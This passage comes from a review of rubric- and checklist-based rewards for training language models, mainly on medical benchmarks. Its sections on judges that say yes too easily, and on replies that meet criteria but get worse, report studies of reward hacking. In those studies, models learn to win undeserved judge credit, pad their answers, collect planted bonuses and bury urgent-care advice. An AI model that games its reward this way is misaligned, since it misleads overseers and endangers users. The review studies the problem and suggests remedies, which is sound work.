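In a further test, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rewards in this table are ratings.

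| Information given to the judge | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The reply alone | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for most of the improvement over the first row. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest set of criteria significantly outperformed the reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 37.2 for what appears to be the same set-up as in the fourth row, so differences of about a point may be random. GPT-4o mini graded both the training replies and the main HealthBench tests, so if the model had learned to exploit GPT-4o mini's mistakes, its test scores would have risen too.

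*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method for general instructions:

1. Four small models of different sizes answer each of 130,000 instructions from real users.
2. Qwen2.5-72B lists the ways in which a reply could fail, as yes/no questions with weights from 0 to 100.
3. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two replies to each instruction.
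4. Qwen2.5-72B scores each reply on each question from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 such scores. Where a program can check the answer exactly, for example by counting letters, its result is averaged in too.
5. A weighted average gives each reply's total. The method keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

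The researchers compared this with two other ways of choosing the better reply. One used the same judge, also with 25 scores per reply, but without a checklist. The other used Skywork, a reward model trained specifically to predict which replies people prefer. FollowBench and InFoBench test how well models follow detailed instructions, and the other two benchmarks test general conversation.

| Training | InFoBench | FollowBench (all requirements met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
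|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only one of the three to improve all four results, although Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval. The second row is the more informative comparison because it uses the same judge. The checking programs don't explain the whole difference, since the checklist still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them. However, InFoBench also grades replies with a checklist, which probably favours a model trained on checklists.

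Skywork picked the preferred reply more often than the checklist did on RewardBench, a test for reward models (98.1% against 88.5% on reasoning, and 93.0% against 71.4% on safety). Agreement with human preferences is therefore not enough to predict how useful a score will be in training.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, applied checklists to a model's reasoning instead of its final reply. The judge scored each item on five levels, and a formula averaged the scores. Good reasoning often accompanies a good reply, so they rewarded only the part of the checklist score that the reply's score didn't predict. They tested this on five models, using GPT-4.1 to compare each one with a version trained the same way but without the checklist. The checklist versions' win rates exceeded their loss rates by 8 to 11 percentage points.

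### When the judge says yes too easily

The earlier formula for the expected score, f + (s − f)q, treats f, the judge's rate of undeserved yeses, as fixed. Training can raise f, because the model earns the same reward for an undeserved yes as for a deserved one, and so learns to write more replies that get undeserved yeses.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the judge's verdicts. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and counted how many all three checkers rejected.

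| Training judge | Agreement with the checkers before training | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76–83% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical training with GPT-4o mini as the judge, about two thirds of the new credits were undeserved by this measure. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as the judge, so their trained models may have exploited it too.

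The judges gave undeserved credit in three ways, each about equally often. They gave credit when a reply met only part of a compound criterion, treated something the reply only implied as if it were stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions were nearly the same for both. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help even with a strong judge.

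Some judges are much worse from the start. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly answered yes on 37% of all the medical criteria and wrongly answered no on only 1%. In the study by Liu, Guo and colleagues, a version of the same model judged the reasoning on five levels instead of yes or no.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased the reward by adding 0.5 whenever a reply had some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself or a blessing for the user. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It did so sooner when the feature was already more common in good replies. Ordinary training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Such a large bonus exaggerates the harm, but the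 late starts suggest that a short trial run can miss the problem.

### When the replies meet the criteria but get worse

Even a perfect judge would miss some flaws, because a checklist can't list every way for a reply to be bad. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare replies from before and after training with the stronger judge. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the medical criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

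The weights probably explain much of this. In the criteria Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90% of the weight was for including something and 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76% and 22.5%. During training, replies went from meeting 27.6% of the "include" criteria to meeting 42.5%, but they met a slightly smaller share of the others. The replies also grew longer and contained more false claims.

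*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes higher-scoring but worse answers to the aggregation rule. When a parent writes "My baby has a fever", a correct decision about urgent care may add no more to the score than a reminder about fluids, which is much easier to produce. After training with the weighted share of medical criteria met as its reward, Qwen3-4B answered that message with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' consensus criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

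The researchers tried several changes to the reward. The table shows the trained models' scores on the two kinds of HealthBench criteria, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Reward | Consensus criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted share | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted share with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted share with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
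| Same criteria in groups, each of which must pass as a whole | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating based on the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a clause that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter replies barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in the consensus score. Grouping items helped more, because an easy item adds no points if the rest of its group fails. A voiding clause fails the whole group if, for example, the reply delays urgent care. Yet no reward brought the consensus score back to its level before training. A penalty for moving too far from the original model restored it, but only by preventing the model from learning much.

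Ordinary fine-tuning on example replies did better on the consensus criteria, at 66.3, and about as well as the best rewards on HealthBench overall. But its score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell from 65.2 to 59.5, while the model trained with the rewritten groups scored 65.1. The problem also depends on the task. With the weighted share, a comparable measure of quality fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing.

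### A computed total or an overall rating

The KMed team compared the two kinds of reward directly, with the same criteria, over 200 training steps.

| Reward | Hard | Hard, length-adjusted | Professional | Professional, length-adjusted | Positive criteria met in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted share | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 | 89.6% |
| Overall rating | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 | 72.9% |

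The weighted share produced higher scores before the length adjustment but much lower ones after it, because the replies had grown to about twice the length. The KMed team suggests that a judge giving an overall rating eventually stops raising it for additional items, while the formula adds points for every item. The team chose the overall rating for this stage of training.

All three studies that compared an overall rating with a fixed formula favour the overall rating in some way, but the KMed report's evidence comes from one training run, and the length adjustment penalizes long replies by design. When a formula gives each item a fixed value, a model can learn during training to collect the points that are easiest to earn. An overall rating is harder to exploit in this way, though training with it also left Qwen3-4B well below its original consensus score.

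Replacing the weighted share with an all-must-pass rule has a different drawback. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when all the criteria were merged into one, every reply received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups, so the model could learn nothing from those groups.

### Remedies and checks

Penalties for faults are an obvious remedy, but models don't seem to write them well. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2. They suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria requires knowing which mistakes a model will make. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, removing the voiding clauses lowered the consensus score from 36.8 to 34.5, about the size of the variation between runs. In early tests of the checklist method for general instructions, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a reply instead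 of the reply. The researchers added a question to every checklist about whether the reply addresses the request directly and without off-topic material, but they don't report its effect.

Another approach is to revise the questions during training. In KMed's last stage, a model wrote new questions for each prompt after reading the trained model's current replies and four replies by other models. This raised the score by 3.1 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.5 on HealthBench Professional. These scores aren't adjusted for length, so they don't show whether the new questions reduced padding.

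A stronger judge clearly helps but costs more. A cheaper option is to train with one judge and occasionally use others as checkers to decide when to stop. The training score can't show when to stop, because in the runs with GPT-4o mini it kept rising after the checkers' score had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no judge. The model writes replies with the criteria in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same replies without the criteria. That gap closes as the model comes to produce such replies unprompted. The signal followed the checkers' scores closely within each run (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked at about the same time.

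Some problems can be detected before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's replies to 300 medical cases and scored them again with the weighted share. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, so training on that reward would do little to discourage a model from leaving the advice out.

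Human checks are the hardest to replace. Physicians wrote the criteria in these medical studies, but models graded the replies, and strong models can reach opposite conclusions about whether training helped. When two models compared science answers without any criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 90%. Only people who know the science could determine which judge was right.
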